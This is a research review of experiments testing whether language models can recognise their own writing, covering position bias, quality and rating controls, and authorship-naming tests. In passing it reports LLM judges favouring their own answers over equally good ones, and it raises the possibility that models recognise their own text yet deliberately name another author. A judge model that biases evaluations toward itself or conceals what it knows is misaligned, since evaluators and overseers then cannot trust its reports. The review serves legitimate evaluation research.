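Position bias matters most for the sibling results. Sonnet and Haiku scored 49% and 50% against each other on 100-word answers, but Sonnet picked the second answer in 82% of its pairs and Haiku in 92%. They may have had some ability to tell their texts apart that this test could hardly detect, so the scores aren't clear evidence that they can't.

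### Asking which answer the judge prefers

Davidson and colleagues then reran the paired tests with the same questions and answers, but asked the judge which answer it preferred instead of which it had written. The overall pattern stayed the same, with weaker models preferring the answers of stronger ones and stronger models preferring their own.

On average, the judges chose their own answers slightly more often when asked which answer they preferred than when asked which one they had written. The rates were 54.8% and 52.9% with the 100-word limit, and 53.7% and 52.0% with the 250-word limit. If the judges had known something about authorship that was unrelated to quality, they should have chosen their own answers more often when asked about authorship.

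GPT-4's answers changed most between being asked which text it preferred and which it had written. With the 100-word limit, it preferred its own answer in 63% of pairs but said it had written that answer in only 53%. Against Command R+, the figures were 86% and 67%. So GPT-4 did not treat the two questions as quite the same, but it would have identified its own text more often by picking the answer it preferred. With the 250-word limit, the gap between its averages shrank to less than three points.

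Judges could answer the two questions similarly because they recognise their own answers and prefer them for that reason, as Panickssery and colleagues proposed, rather than because they use quality to decide authorship. That cannot be the main explanation for these results, because Command R+, GPT-3.5 and other weak judges mostly preferred answers that were not their own.

### Hiding and swapping the questions

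If judges choose the best answer to a question, hiding the question should make the choice harder. Davidson and colleagues first tried showing only the two answers, which made little difference. With the 100-word limit, Opus's average score fell from 70% to 66% and Llama 3 70B's from 73% to 69%. The judges could presumably infer the question, and two answers to the same question are easy to compare even without it.

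The experimenters then paired answers to different questions, again without showing the questions. The judge might see one model's poem next to another's explanation of quantum computing. It could still look for its own style, but it could no longer compare the quality of two answers to the same question. Most scores moved towards 50%. Llama 3 70B fell from 73% to 59%, while GPT-3.5, which had picked other models' answers more often than its own, rose from 43% to 48%.

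That supports the quality explanation, because a judge that could recognise its own style should have lost less. The support is limited, though, because differences in style are also easier to notice when two models answer the same question.

Opus is again the exception, still choosing its own answer 63% of the time when the questions were unrelated. This may not be recognition, because other judges shown the same pairs claimed Opus's answer over their own 57% of the time, almost as often as when both models had answered the same question. Something in Opus's writing, perhaps its fluency or politeness, led judges to pick it even when they could not judge how well it had answered. The same quality could have led Opus to pick it too.

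### Preambles and refusals

Some answers contained obvious signs of which model wrote them. Llama 3 70B tended to open with a compliment, such as "What a great question!". Opus often refused, or partly refused but then answered. For example, it declined to sing the alphabet song backwards on the grounds that the song was probably under copyright. Davidson and colleagues used GPT-4 to label answers that had a preamble or a refusal, and called the rest clean. The table gives some judges' paired scores on answers without a length limit.

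| Judge | Clean answers | With a preamble | With a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 58 | 68 | 73 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57 | 73 | 77 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51 | 65 | 71 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 50 | 57 | 65 |
| GPT-4 | 40 | 54 | 48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32 | 24 | 26 |

Much of the apparent success came from these markers. On clean answers without a length limit, only Opus and Llama 3 70B stayed clearly above 50%. When clean answers were limited to 100 words, Opus scored 62% and Llama 3 70B scored 67%.

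Davidson and colleagues accept that preambles and refusals do not explain the remaining accuracy above 50%. But this accuracy is not enough to show that models recognise their own text, because removing these markers does not make the answers equally good. Opus and Llama 3 70B wrote the answers that other judges most often claimed as their own, so a judge that looked for the best answer would also score above 50% on their answers without these markers.

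The results on refusals are harder to explain if models simply pick the best answer. Opus and Llama 3 70B identified their own answers more often when those answers contained a refusal, even though a refusal usually makes an answer less useful. With the 100-word limit, Llama 3 70B did so 88% of the time. Perhaps these models had information about their own tendency to refuse, which would be a crude form of self-knowledge.

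The models may also have rated the refusals as better answers. Several security questions asked about experiences that no model has had, such as a childhood memory or a concert. GPT-3.5 invented a childhood spent playing in the sprinklers with its siblings, whereas Llama 3 70B first stated that it was an AI and had no childhood memories. A judge trained to value honesty could prefer the second answer whoever wrote it. Splitting the preference results by whether the answer was a refusal would help test this explanation. If Llama 3 70B picked its refusals as its own much more often than it preferred them, that would be evidence against it.

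### Does preference training make "mine" mean "best"?

Davidson and colleagues propose an explanation for why a model would claim a better model's answer as its own. In preference training, people or other models compare alternative answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they favour. The model sees many related answers and learns which ones earn a high reward. Judging an answer can be easier than writing one, so a weak model may learn to recognise good answers that it could never produce. When someone asks which answer is its own, it picks the one closest to a high-reward answer, the only target its training has given it.

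This explains why a model claims the answer it rates highest, but not why models from different companies agree on which answer that is. The researchers also conjecture that these models learn to aim at similar answers because companies collect preferences from large groups of people, and large groups probably have similar tastes on average.

The conjecture is plausible, but the experiment does not test it against simpler explanations. A judge that cannot identify its own answer might reason that it is a good model, so the better answer is more likely to be its own. That reasoning is sensible, but its premise is false if the judge is GPT-3.5 and its rival is Opus. Or the judge might ignore the unfamiliar question about authorship and answer the more common one about quality. GPT-3.5 seems to have done something similar after Panickssery and colleagues trained it to pick the longer summary,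 since it kept picking by length when they changed the question.

These explanations make different predictions. If a judge reasons from its reputation, it should start claiming the worse answer once it learns that its rival is the stronger model. If it is following a habit from training, that information should matter less. The training conjecture also predicts that the tendency to claim the best answer appears, or grows sharply, during preference training. Davidson and colleagues tested only finished chat models, so their data cannot show when the tendency appeared. Researchers could test this on open models such as OLMo, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training.

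The evidence that models pick the strongest answer is indirect, because nobody rated the answers independently. The researchers inferred quality from the resemblance between the judges' shared ranking and public leaderboards such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and they acknowledge that the quality explanation is therefore a conjecture. GPT-4 was a clear exception. It was near the top of the leaderboards in 2024, but when other models tried to identify their own answers, they chose GPT-4's instead only half of the time, less often than they chose Llama 3 70B's. The judges may have shared a preference for an appealing style rather than for correctness or skill.

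Later researchers did measure quality, though mostly to study which answers judges prefer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with objectively correct answers and found that strong models favoured their own answers mainly because those answers were better. But quality did not explain all of the preference, because when strong models were wrong, they chose their own answers more often than weak models did, especially on mathematics and general knowledge. St. Amand and colleagues (2026) ran an authorship test with newer models, used people's votes to measure the models' strength, and found the same asymmetry as in 2024.

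Two other studies seem to disagree about whether weak models favour their own answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), weak models received low scores from most judges, including themselves, and the apparent self-preference was no longer significant once quality was accounted for. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and every judge, even the weak ones, favoured its own. The average judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did.

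A weak judge can favour its own answer and still prefer stronger models' answers. If the other judges rank its answer seventh out of eight and it ranks that answer sixth, it favours itself by one place but still prefers five other models' answers. The 2024 authorship results show the same pattern. GPT-3.5 claimed its own answer 43% of the time, while its rivals claimed that answer 36% of the time. A score below 50% therefore doesn't show that a judge gives its own answers no advantage.

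### The strongest answer or the most similar one?

A judge might instead claim the answer that most resembles its own writing. A weak judge that claims the strongest answer should score below 50% against a stronger model. If it goes by resemblance, it should score 50% against a near twin and more against every other model, because its own answer should resemble its writing at least as much as any rival's does. It should never score 30% against an unrelated model, as GPT-3.5 did against Opus.

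GPT-3.5's choices among its rivals' answers also suggest that family resemblance didn't guide it. With the 100-word limit, it claimed Llama 3 70B's answers over its own 66% of the time, GPT-4's 65% and Opus's 64%. If it had, GPT-4's answers should have stood out. There may still be a small family effect, because the other two weakest judges, Gemini and Command R+, claimed GPT-4's answers somewhat less often than those of Opus and Llama 3 70B. But each figure has an error of up to about three points, so the difference is too small to rely on.

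Davidson and colleagues measured directly how similar the models' answers were. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and compared models with a measure called MAUVE. The score approaches 1 when two models' answers have similar embeddings and falls as the embeddings diverge. The judges that scored well wrote answers very different from the other models', while most of the weaker judges wrote answers similar to one another's.

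Being widely admired raised the scores of Opus and Llama 3 70B, though it may not have helped them recognise their own answers. Their distinctive styles could also have helped, since a distinctive style should be easier to recognise, but Gemini is evidence against this. Its answers also stood apart from those of the other weak models, yet it claimed its own only 43% of the time.

Models tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similarly judges and the models they graded behaved on the same questions, including how often their answers agreed, and found an average correlation of 0.84 between this similarity and the judges' scores. Some of this is because accurate models tend to behave alike, but a significant relationship remained after controlling for accuracy. It was strongest in judges with fewer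 than 32 billion parameters.

A judge may therefore give extra credit to a model that reasons similarly and still claim a much stronger model's answer as its own. The 2024 results suggest that strength is the main influence on claims of authorship, though resemblance may have a smaller effect. They rule out resemblance to the judge's actual writing as the main cause, but a model trained to be a helpful assistant may instead claim whichever answer best fits its ideal of how that assistant writes. If better models come closer to that ideal, a judge that looks for "the assistant" will make the same choices as one that looks for the best answer.

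Pairing answers that are equally good but differ in style would help show whether a model is picking its own answer or the stronger one, since a judge that looks only for quality would have no basis for choosing. Bai and colleagues removed the comparison by showing the model one text and asking it to name the author.

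## Can models name themselves as the author from a list?

In October 2025, Bai and colleagues tested ten then-current models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and concluded that they consistently fail to recognise their own text. The models had written short essays on everyday subjects such as remote work, blockchain and city life, about 100 words long in one pool of 1,000 texts and about 500 words long in the other. In one test, a model had to say whether it had written a given text. In the other, it had to choose the author from a list of the ten models.

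The experimenters repeated both tests with a hint that one of ten named models had written the text, but the results changed little. The naming test already included the list, so the hint added almost nothing there. In the yes-or-no test, the hint gave the judge new information, but not which of the ten models it was.

### Nearly every guess was GPT or Claude

The judges named the right author 10 to 11% of the time, and random guessing would score 10%. Only five of the ten models ever named themselves on the short texts, and only four on the long ones. The GPT and Claude families received 94.0% of the guesses on short texts and 97.7% on long ones, although they had written only 40% of each pool. GPT-4.1 always named itself, but this is weak evidence that it recognises its own text, because the other judges also named it far too often.

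Overall accuracy is a poor measure of self-recognition because other models wrote nine-tenths of the texts. A judge that named itself for every text it wrote, and guessed at random among the other nine models for the rest, would score only 20%. A judge that named itself for 30% of its own texts and 10% of the others, and guessed the same way otherwise, would score 12%. The number of models that never named themselves is more informative.

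The number of answers behind these figures is also unclear. Bai and colleagues report 10,000 for each pool, but their margins of error, about two percentage points either way, are consistent with a sample of 1,000. With 10,000 independent answers, an accuracy of 10.9% would be significantly above chance, though still very low.

### Crediting good prose to famous models

For the long texts, Bai and colleagues analysed the reasoning that GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM wrote before they answered. The judges often ranked the candidate models, with GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini at the top, and took polished writing as a sign of a top-ranked author. A judge that reasons like this decides that the text is good and that good texts come from GPT or Claude, so it can name an author without considering its own writing style.

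The judges also drew conclusions from the names on the list. They took "mini" to mean less sophisticated and "flash" to mean fast but shallow. The Gemini version on the list was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may be why it received so few guesses despite its high rank. Claude expected Chinese models to write slightly differently, and GLM, itself a Chinese model, suggested that a Chinese model might have stylistic limitations in English.

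GPT-5 once credited a text by Gemini to Claude because the text contained the pattern "not merely X but Y", which GPT-5 considered typical of Claude. When Bai and colleagues counted the phrase "not merely" in the long texts, Gemini used it more than any other model, and Claude used it much less. GPT-5 had picked out a real feature of the author's style but linked it to the wrong model. A judge could likewise pick out one of its own habits in a text and attribute it to another model.

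Reputation may not explain all of the guesses. "GPT" and "Claude" are also common names in text about chatbots, so a judge that can't tell who wrote a text might choose them just because they are familiar. If reputation is the cause, the judges should name GPT and Claude more often for good texts than for bad ones, whereas quality should make little difference if the cause is familiarity. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what determined its answer.

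There is better evidence that a famous name changes how good a text seems. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one blog post each on ten subjects. The models then chose the best post on each subject, with no author labels, correct labels or false ones. Gemini chose its own post 45% of the time without labels but only 11% with correct labels. Claude chose its own post 47% of the time without labels, 60% with correct labels and 18% when that post was labelled "Gemini". Thirty posts are too few for exact figures, but the changes are large.

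This experiment cannot fully separate reputation from self-preference, because Claude could take the label "Claude" to mean both that a well-regarded model had written the post and that the post was its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoided the problem by leaving out model names. Ten newer judges rated sets of story ideas that models had selected, each labelled either "your own selection" or as another language model's. The same sets scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when labelled as the judge's own, and all ten judges showed this tendency, including a newer Gemini. If the 2025 models shared it, a low opinion of their own work does not explain why they avoided naming themselves. Gemini's low ratings of its own posts in the earlier experiment may have been a reaction to the name "Gemini".

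### Is a score below 90% a failure?

Bai and colleagues found that judges also failed the yes-or-no test, which does not require them to know any names. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, both below the 90% that a judge would get by always saying "no".

But a judge with real sensitivity can also score below 90%. Suppose a judge claims 30 of its own 100 texts and 90 of the 900 texts by others. It is right about 30 texts that it claims and 810 that it denies, so its accuracy is 84%. Its d′ is still 0.76. A fairer baseline is a judge that says "yes" equally often but at random. If c is the share of texts it claims, its accuracy is

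0.1c + 0.9(1 − c) = 0.9 − 0.8c.

The judge in the example claims 12% of the pool, so its random counterpart would score 80.4%.

The 90% baseline also rewards a judge for rarely claiming a text, even if it has some ability to recognise its own. To maximise accuracy on this pool, a judge should claim a text only if the evidence is at least nine times as likely to come from its own text as from another author's. If the evidence is normally distributed, a judge with a d′ of 0.76 would then claim fewer than 1% of its own texts and score 90.0%. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok had similar hit rates, near zero, which may mean that they had no sensitivity or that they were very cautious.

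Bai and colleagues say that these four models kept a high precision (the share of their claims that were correct) by answering "no" to nearly everything, but answering "no" does not in itself raise precision. If a judge claims texts at random, about 10% of its claims will be correct, however few it makes. High precision would therefore suggest some sensitivity, although with so few claims it could also be luck.

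All ten models had F1 scores below 30%. F1 combines the hit rate and precision into one number. The judge in the example would get 27%, so a score below 30% does not rule out real sensitivity either.

GLM, Claude and Gemini had the opposite problem and claimed many texts they had not written. The lowest accuracy on the long texts was 11.4%, which is only possible if the judge claimed at least 87% of the other authors' texts. That judge must have been Gemini, the only model that mostly answered "yes" to the long texts. Gemini accounts for more than a third of the drop in average accuracy between the short and long texts, so the drop is weak evidence that models recognise longer texts less well.

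On the short texts, the lowest accuracy was 47.9%, and all ten models answered "no" more often than "yes". Together, these results imply that the lowest-scoring judge claimed fewer than 40% of its own texts and more than 46% of the rest, so it was worse than random guessing at picking out its own writing. This judge was probably GLM, which claimed nearly half of the pool. Bai and colleagues suggest that GLM confuses itself with Claude and claims texts based on their quality.

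The hit and false-alarm rates therefore show that some judges were strongly biased towards naming themselves and others against it, and that at least one had no useful ability to recognise its own texts. The rates do not show that the cautious models lacked this ability, and testing that would require measuring the judge's confidence, as Ackerman and Panickssery did.

### Recognition, names and willingness

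To name itself as the author, a judge has to recognise the text, know its own name and be willing to claim authorship. If these steps are independent, then for a text the judge wrote,

P(names itself) = P(recognises the text) × P(knows its name) × P(is willing to claim it).

A judge that recognises 80% of its texts, but succeeds at each of the other two steps only half the time, will name itself as the author of 20% of them. This looks like poor recognition, although recognition is the step it does best.

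Bai and colleagues asked each model "Who are you?" ten times to test whether it could identify itself. Nine models gave the right family every time, but GLM called itself Claude in half of the trials. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never gave their exact names.

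*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) had already described several forms of this confusion, such as GPT-4 introducing itself as GPT-3. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial questions to test whether models would misstate their identity. Models that named the wrong developer mostly chose Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the developers of the models that Bai and colleagues' judges ranked highest.

A GPT model that doesn't know its exact name is at a serious disadvantage, because the list contained three GPT models. GPT-5, which sometimes took its own name for an invented one, would probably have chosen one of the other two even if it had recognised its own style. But each of the other seven models was the only one from its developer, so Grok, for example, could pick itself out without knowing that it was Grok 4. All of these models except GLM knew their family, so not knowing their exact names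 doesn't explain why most of them never named themselves. This is the strongest argument for Bai and colleagues' conclusion, although a model that can answer "Who are you?" may still fail to use that knowledge when it decides who wrote a text.

A judge may also avoid naming itself as the author, as GPT-5 did when it was unsure. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models not to show self-recognition, so that the models do not appear conscious. A model trained this way could recognise its own text and still name another model.

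An experimenter can test for recognition without requiring the judge to name itself or claim authorship, by checking whether it answers differently for its own texts than for other models' texts. If GLM attributed 60% of its own texts to Claude but only 30% of similar texts by other models, it would have detected something distinctive about its own writing, despite giving the wrong name.

### Newer models can name the developer

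By November 2026, the best models had become very good at identifying which company's model wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers for *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They asked five judges which model had written each text, without giving them a list. The table shows how often the judges were right.

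| Judge | Right developer, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | Right developer, texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The two studies differ in more than the age of the models. Desai and colleagues used mostly longer texts and had their judges list observations with supporting quotes before answering, whereas Bai and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens. Still, the three best judges' results show that a model can identify a developer's style from a single text, which the 2025 results gave little reason to expect.

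Models still favour famous names. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly every text. Sol correctly attributed 83% of the texts by OpenAI models, but this is weak evidence that it recognises its own family, because it also often named OpenAI for other texts. Even Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic.

Some of these errors may reflect a real similarity in style. The three best judges credited Claude with at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and found some of Claude's typical features in them, such as its dry wit. Anthropic has accused the developers of both models of training on Claude's output. But Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also credited Claude with most texts by Kimi K2, one of the models in the 2025 study, although they found far fewer of Claude's features in them. They seem to have chosen Claude for those texts because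 the name was familiar.

The judges named exact models much less often, and mainly older ones. Opus 5.5 identified the exact model for about half of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, and it never named itself, even for its own texts.

None of the three best judges did better on texts from its own developer than on texts from the other two large developers. Opus 5.5 attributed 84% of its own 74 texts to Anthropic, while Gemini 4 Argon did so for 96% of them. Opus 5.5 evidently recognises Claude's style in most cases, but having written the texts gave it no visible advantage over a competitor's model.

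## Does any recognition remain once quality is controlled?

If models tend to claim the better text as their own, as Davidson and colleagues first reported in 2024, a strong model will seem to recognise its own writing even if it can't. A fairer test is whether it can tell its text from that of a model that writes equally well. In August 2026, St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well about twenty models do this and measured how much the result depends on how the experimenter asks.

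### Four kinds of text, four kinds of test

The study used 21 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three sizes of Llama 3.1. It ran three of the models both with and without written reasoning before each answer, which made 24 judges. Newer models now outperform all of them.

Each model responded to 250 prompts: 50 WikiHow articles to summarise, 100 requests from people's conversations with chatbots, 50 questions on sensitive subjects, such as a request for help faking a bank statement, and 50 programming problems. The instructions asked for long, detailed summaries, so the judges had more text to assess than the single sentences in the 2024 BBC tests.

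The judges took paired and individual tests, each in two versions. In the outside-input version, a single user message contained all the text. For the paired test, the user also told the judge that it had written one of the two responses in another conversation. In the earlier-turns version, the candidate text appeared as the judge's own replies. For the paired test, the conversation showed the user asking the same question twice and the judge answering both times. The user then told the judge that one reply was really another model's text and asked which was the original. Only 13 judges took the earlier-turns version.

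In the paired outside-input test, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked their own text about 80% of the time or more in all four domains. Qwen 3.0 80B did so about 95% of the time on summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below 50% in several domains.

Most scores moved towards 50% when the judges saw one text at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to eighth and Qwen 3.0 80B from third to twelfth. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that a second text helps because the judge has twice as much to read and can see where the two differ. Having two texts also makes it easier to pick the better one.

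The domain mattered too, though no domain was easiest for every judge. Models that wrote reasoning first mostly did best on the sensitive questions, but reasoning made Opus 4.1 markedly worse at recognising its own code. GPT-OSS 120B refused to answer most of the sensitive questions, and it did much better on them in individual tests than in paired ones. It may have recognised its answers by the refusals while knowing little else about its own writing.

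These differences help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Bai and colleagues found near-chance accuracy when they asked about single texts and long lists of names, while most of the positive results came from paired tests.

### How accuracy changes with the rival's strength

St. Amand and colleagues measured quality using ratings from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

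The votes feed into a rating on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for the score that model A can expect against model B, counting a tie as half a win:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead 64%. In the March 2026 ratings that the study used, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score, 1211, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the highest, 1453.

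The Elo distance is the judge's rating minus the generator's, so it is positive when the judge is the stronger model. St. Amand and colleagues fitted the line

accuracy = α + β · (Elo distance),

with a separate α for each judge in each domain and one slope, β, for all of them. The slope therefore compares a judge's results against weaker rivals with the same judge's results against stronger ones. They left out Qwen 2.5 7B, which has no Arena rating.

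Accuracy rose with the distance in all four tests. The judges were almost always right against much weaker generators and fell below chance against stronger ones. The distance accounted for 23% to 34% of the variation (R²) in each judge's scores, depending on the test.

Scores below 50% mean that the judges favoured the stronger models' texts, not that they couldn't tell those texts from their own. Stronger models' texts probably aren't harder to distinguish, either. In *LLMTrace* (2025), a study of how to find machine-written passages, detectors did slightly better on text from models with higher Arena ratings.

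In the paired outside-input test, accuracy changed by 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points. Arena's voters show almost the same sensitivity, since a 100-point lead raises a model's expected share of votes from 50% to 64%. The judges' answers about which text they wrote therefore depend on the rival's strength about as much as human votes on quality would. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the prompts and the judges differ.

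The slopes for individual tests are much shallower, at 6 and 5 points per 100, but much of this comes from the scoring. Half of the score depends on the judge's own texts, which are the same whoever the rival is, so only the other half can change with the rival's rating. Doubling the slopes to allow for this gives 12 and 10, compared with 15 and 9 in the paired tests. A judge can therefore still use quality as a guide to authorship when it sees one text at a time.

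### Accuracy against an equally rated rival

The line's intercept, its value at an Elo distance of zero, is the accuracy we would expect against a rival with the same rating. It is the study's main test of whether any recognition remains once quality is controlled. The table shows the average intercept in each test and how many judges were above chance.

| Test | Average accuracy at equal ratings | Judges above 50% | 95% interval wholly above 50% |
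|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, outside input | 59.9% | 21 of 23 | 17 |
| Individual, outside input | 54.0% | 19 of 23 | 19 |
| Paired, earlier turns | 59.8% | 12 of 12 | 9 |
| Individual, earlier turns | 51.6% | 8 of 12 | 8 |

The intervals are somewhat too narrow because the calculation ignores that different judges faced the same rivals' texts. The 23 judges also include only 20 different models. Still, so many results on the same side of 50% are unlikely to be due to luck.

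The estimates vary widely between models, which the averages do not show. The next table gives the estimates, in per cent, for eight of the judges that took all four tests.

| Judge | Paired, outside input | Paired, earlier turns | Individual, outside input | Individual, earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2 | 79.2 | 61.5 | 54.4 |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4 | 71.9 | 51.4 | 51.7 |
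| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.2 | 69.1 | 52.6 | 52.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 56.0 | 59.9 | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.1 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 52.4 | 60.1 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 51.5 | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0 | 51.3 | 45.9 | 51.3 |

Four of these judges (Opus 4.1, Qwen, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o) have intervals entirely above 50% in all four tests, but only Opus 4.1 beats chance by more than four points in each. Its score of 61.5% on single texts means it claimed to have written its own texts 23 percentage points more often than those of an equally rated rival. When the texts appeared as its own earlier replies, the difference was 9 points.

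Qwen did very well on pairs of texts but barely beat chance on single texts. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, at least with outside input. Perhaps GPT-4.1 has some ability to recognise its own writing but doesn't use it when it can compare two answers for quality.

The earlier-turns version made paired tests slightly easier on this measure, raising the average estimate from 58% to 60% for the 12 judges that took both versions. On single texts the average fell from 54% to 52%, and none of the 12 was more than five points from chance. One possible reason is that chat models learn to treat the assistant's replies as their own. That would bias them towards answering yes, which moves scores on single texts towards 50% but matters less in a paired test.

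### Could a quality heuristic still explain the intercepts?

An Arena rating is a rough measure of quality, so a judge may write better than its rating suggests and beat rivals with the same rating by claiming the better text. This can explain one judge's result, but not the average over all judges. If the judges all agreed on which text in each pair was better and claimed that one, two rivals' scores would again add up to 100%, so the average would be about 50% even if the ratings were inaccurate. The actual average was about 60%, compared with about 53% for the much older models that Davidson and colleagues tested.

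That average could also arise without any recognition if strong judges follow quality more consistently than weak ones, as may have happened with Opus and GPT-3.5 in 2024.

Differences in consistency also distort the estimates for individual judges, because the regression fits the same slope to all of them. For example, Llama 3.1 8B is rated about 169 points below the average of the other rated models and 82 points below its nearest rival, so the study has no data on how it performs against a model with an equal rating. Random guessing would have scored 50%, but the regression would have added 25 percentage points for the strength of its rivals and estimated 75% at equal ratings. Its published estimate of 64% corresponds to an actual score of about 39%, which is below chance and therefore no evidence of recognition.

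The estimates are more reliable for judges near the middle of the ratings, where the adjustment is small. Eight of the 23 judges are within 30 points of the average rating, and their estimates in the paired outside-input test average 57%. Qwen 3.0 80B in its reasoning mode reached 72% and GPT-OSS 120B reached 69%, far more than a difference in slope could explain. GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 405B reached only 52%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite 44%. A few models therefore account for most of the recognition that remains after adjusting for quality.

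The other explanation is that judges have different preferences. The same training shapes how a model writes and how it judges writing, so two models may each prefer their own answer even when the answers have equal quality ratings. If each model labels the answer it prefers as its own, both score above 50% without detecting authorship.

Judges do seem to have such tastes. Roytburg and colleagues compared judges' inferior answers with equally inferior answers by other models and still found some self-preference on AlpacaEval, a test of 805 open-ended instructions. It was 11.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5 32B and 22.9 for Gemma 2 9B, but about zero for the three smallest Qwen models. Either recognition or taste could explain this. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, showing judges which model had written each answer reduced their self-preference by about 8%. If judges had favoured their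 own answers because they partly recognised them, we would expect them to do so more when they knew for certain which answers were theirs.

The judge may also have relied on length. St. Amand and colleagues didn't control for it, or for whether the answers were correct. A judge that can use the unusual length of its own answers as a cue would do well against equally rated rivals. Whether that counts as self-recognition is debatable, but it would be a much cruder ability than a score of 78% suggests.

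### Only rivals within 20 points

St. Amand and colleagues also made a more direct comparison, using only pairs of models whose ratings differed by no more than 20 points. This requires no assumption about slopes. Some judges still beat chance. The best in paired tests were Qwen 3.0 80B, with and without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B. The best on single texts were Opus 4.1, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These are largely the models that stood out in the regression, so the two methods give similar results.

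However, counting each model once, only 32 of the 190 possible pairs have published ratings close enough to meet the restriction. Llama 3.1 8B has no comparison model left, and Opus 4.1 has two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers call the results preliminary because so few pairs remain.

They also warn that the restriction leaves a larger share of pairs of models from the same developer, whose texts may be unusually hard to tell apart. This seems to matter less than they suggest, because four of the 32 close pairs share a developer, about the same proportion as in the full set (24 of 190). But it does matter for particular judges. For example, one of Opus 4.1's two remaining rivals is from its own family.

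Among all pairs, stronger judges did much better on the paired test, and the correlation between a judge's rating and its accuracy ranged from 0.58 on summaries to 0.80 on sensitive questions. Among the close pairs, it fell to between 0.03 and 0.27. Stronger judges therefore lose most of their advantage when quality is similar. St. Amand and colleagues also take this to mean that much of the apparent recognition disappears, but the correlation could be near zero even if weak and strong judges alike scored well above 50%.

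So there is no sign here that more capable models are better at recognising their own text. Their high scores in the full set came largely from being compared with weaker models. The pattern was less clear on single texts, where the correlation was 0.48 for code and −0.47 for summaries. That difference is probably due more to the small sample than to the models.

### What does a public rating measure?

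All of these controls use a model's Arena rating to measure how good its answers are. That is reasonable on average, but the rating covers millions of unrelated prompts. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict how well each of 130 chatbots would do on a prompt, given only the prompt. Predictions from the ordinary ratings were somewhat better than a coin flip, and taking the prompt into account added an improvement several times as large.

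Two models with the same rating can therefore write answers of very different quality to the same question. Each score in the authorship study averages over at least 50 prompts, which evens out chance differences between single answers, but not a model's general strength at code or weakness at summaries. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that some models do unusually well on particular tasks, such as complex coding, but that this hardly affects their overall ranking because those tasks are a small part of the data.

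The rating also leaves out some of what makes an answer attractive. People tend to vote for longer and more heavily formatted answers, so Arena adjusts for length, headers, lists and bold type. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted rating has been the default since May 2025. St. Amand and colleagues probably used it. If so, two models with equal ratings may still differ in length and formatting, which a judge could mistake for quality.

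Some ratings may be wrong. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some developers privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best result, and that Arena showed closed commercial models to voters more often than open ones. If such practices raised a judge's rating by 50 points, the regression would underestimate its paired accuracy at equal ratings by 7.5 points. A rating that was 50 points too low would have the opposite effect. Errors of this size could move GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek across the line in either direction, but they could not explain the results for Opus 4.1 or Qwen.

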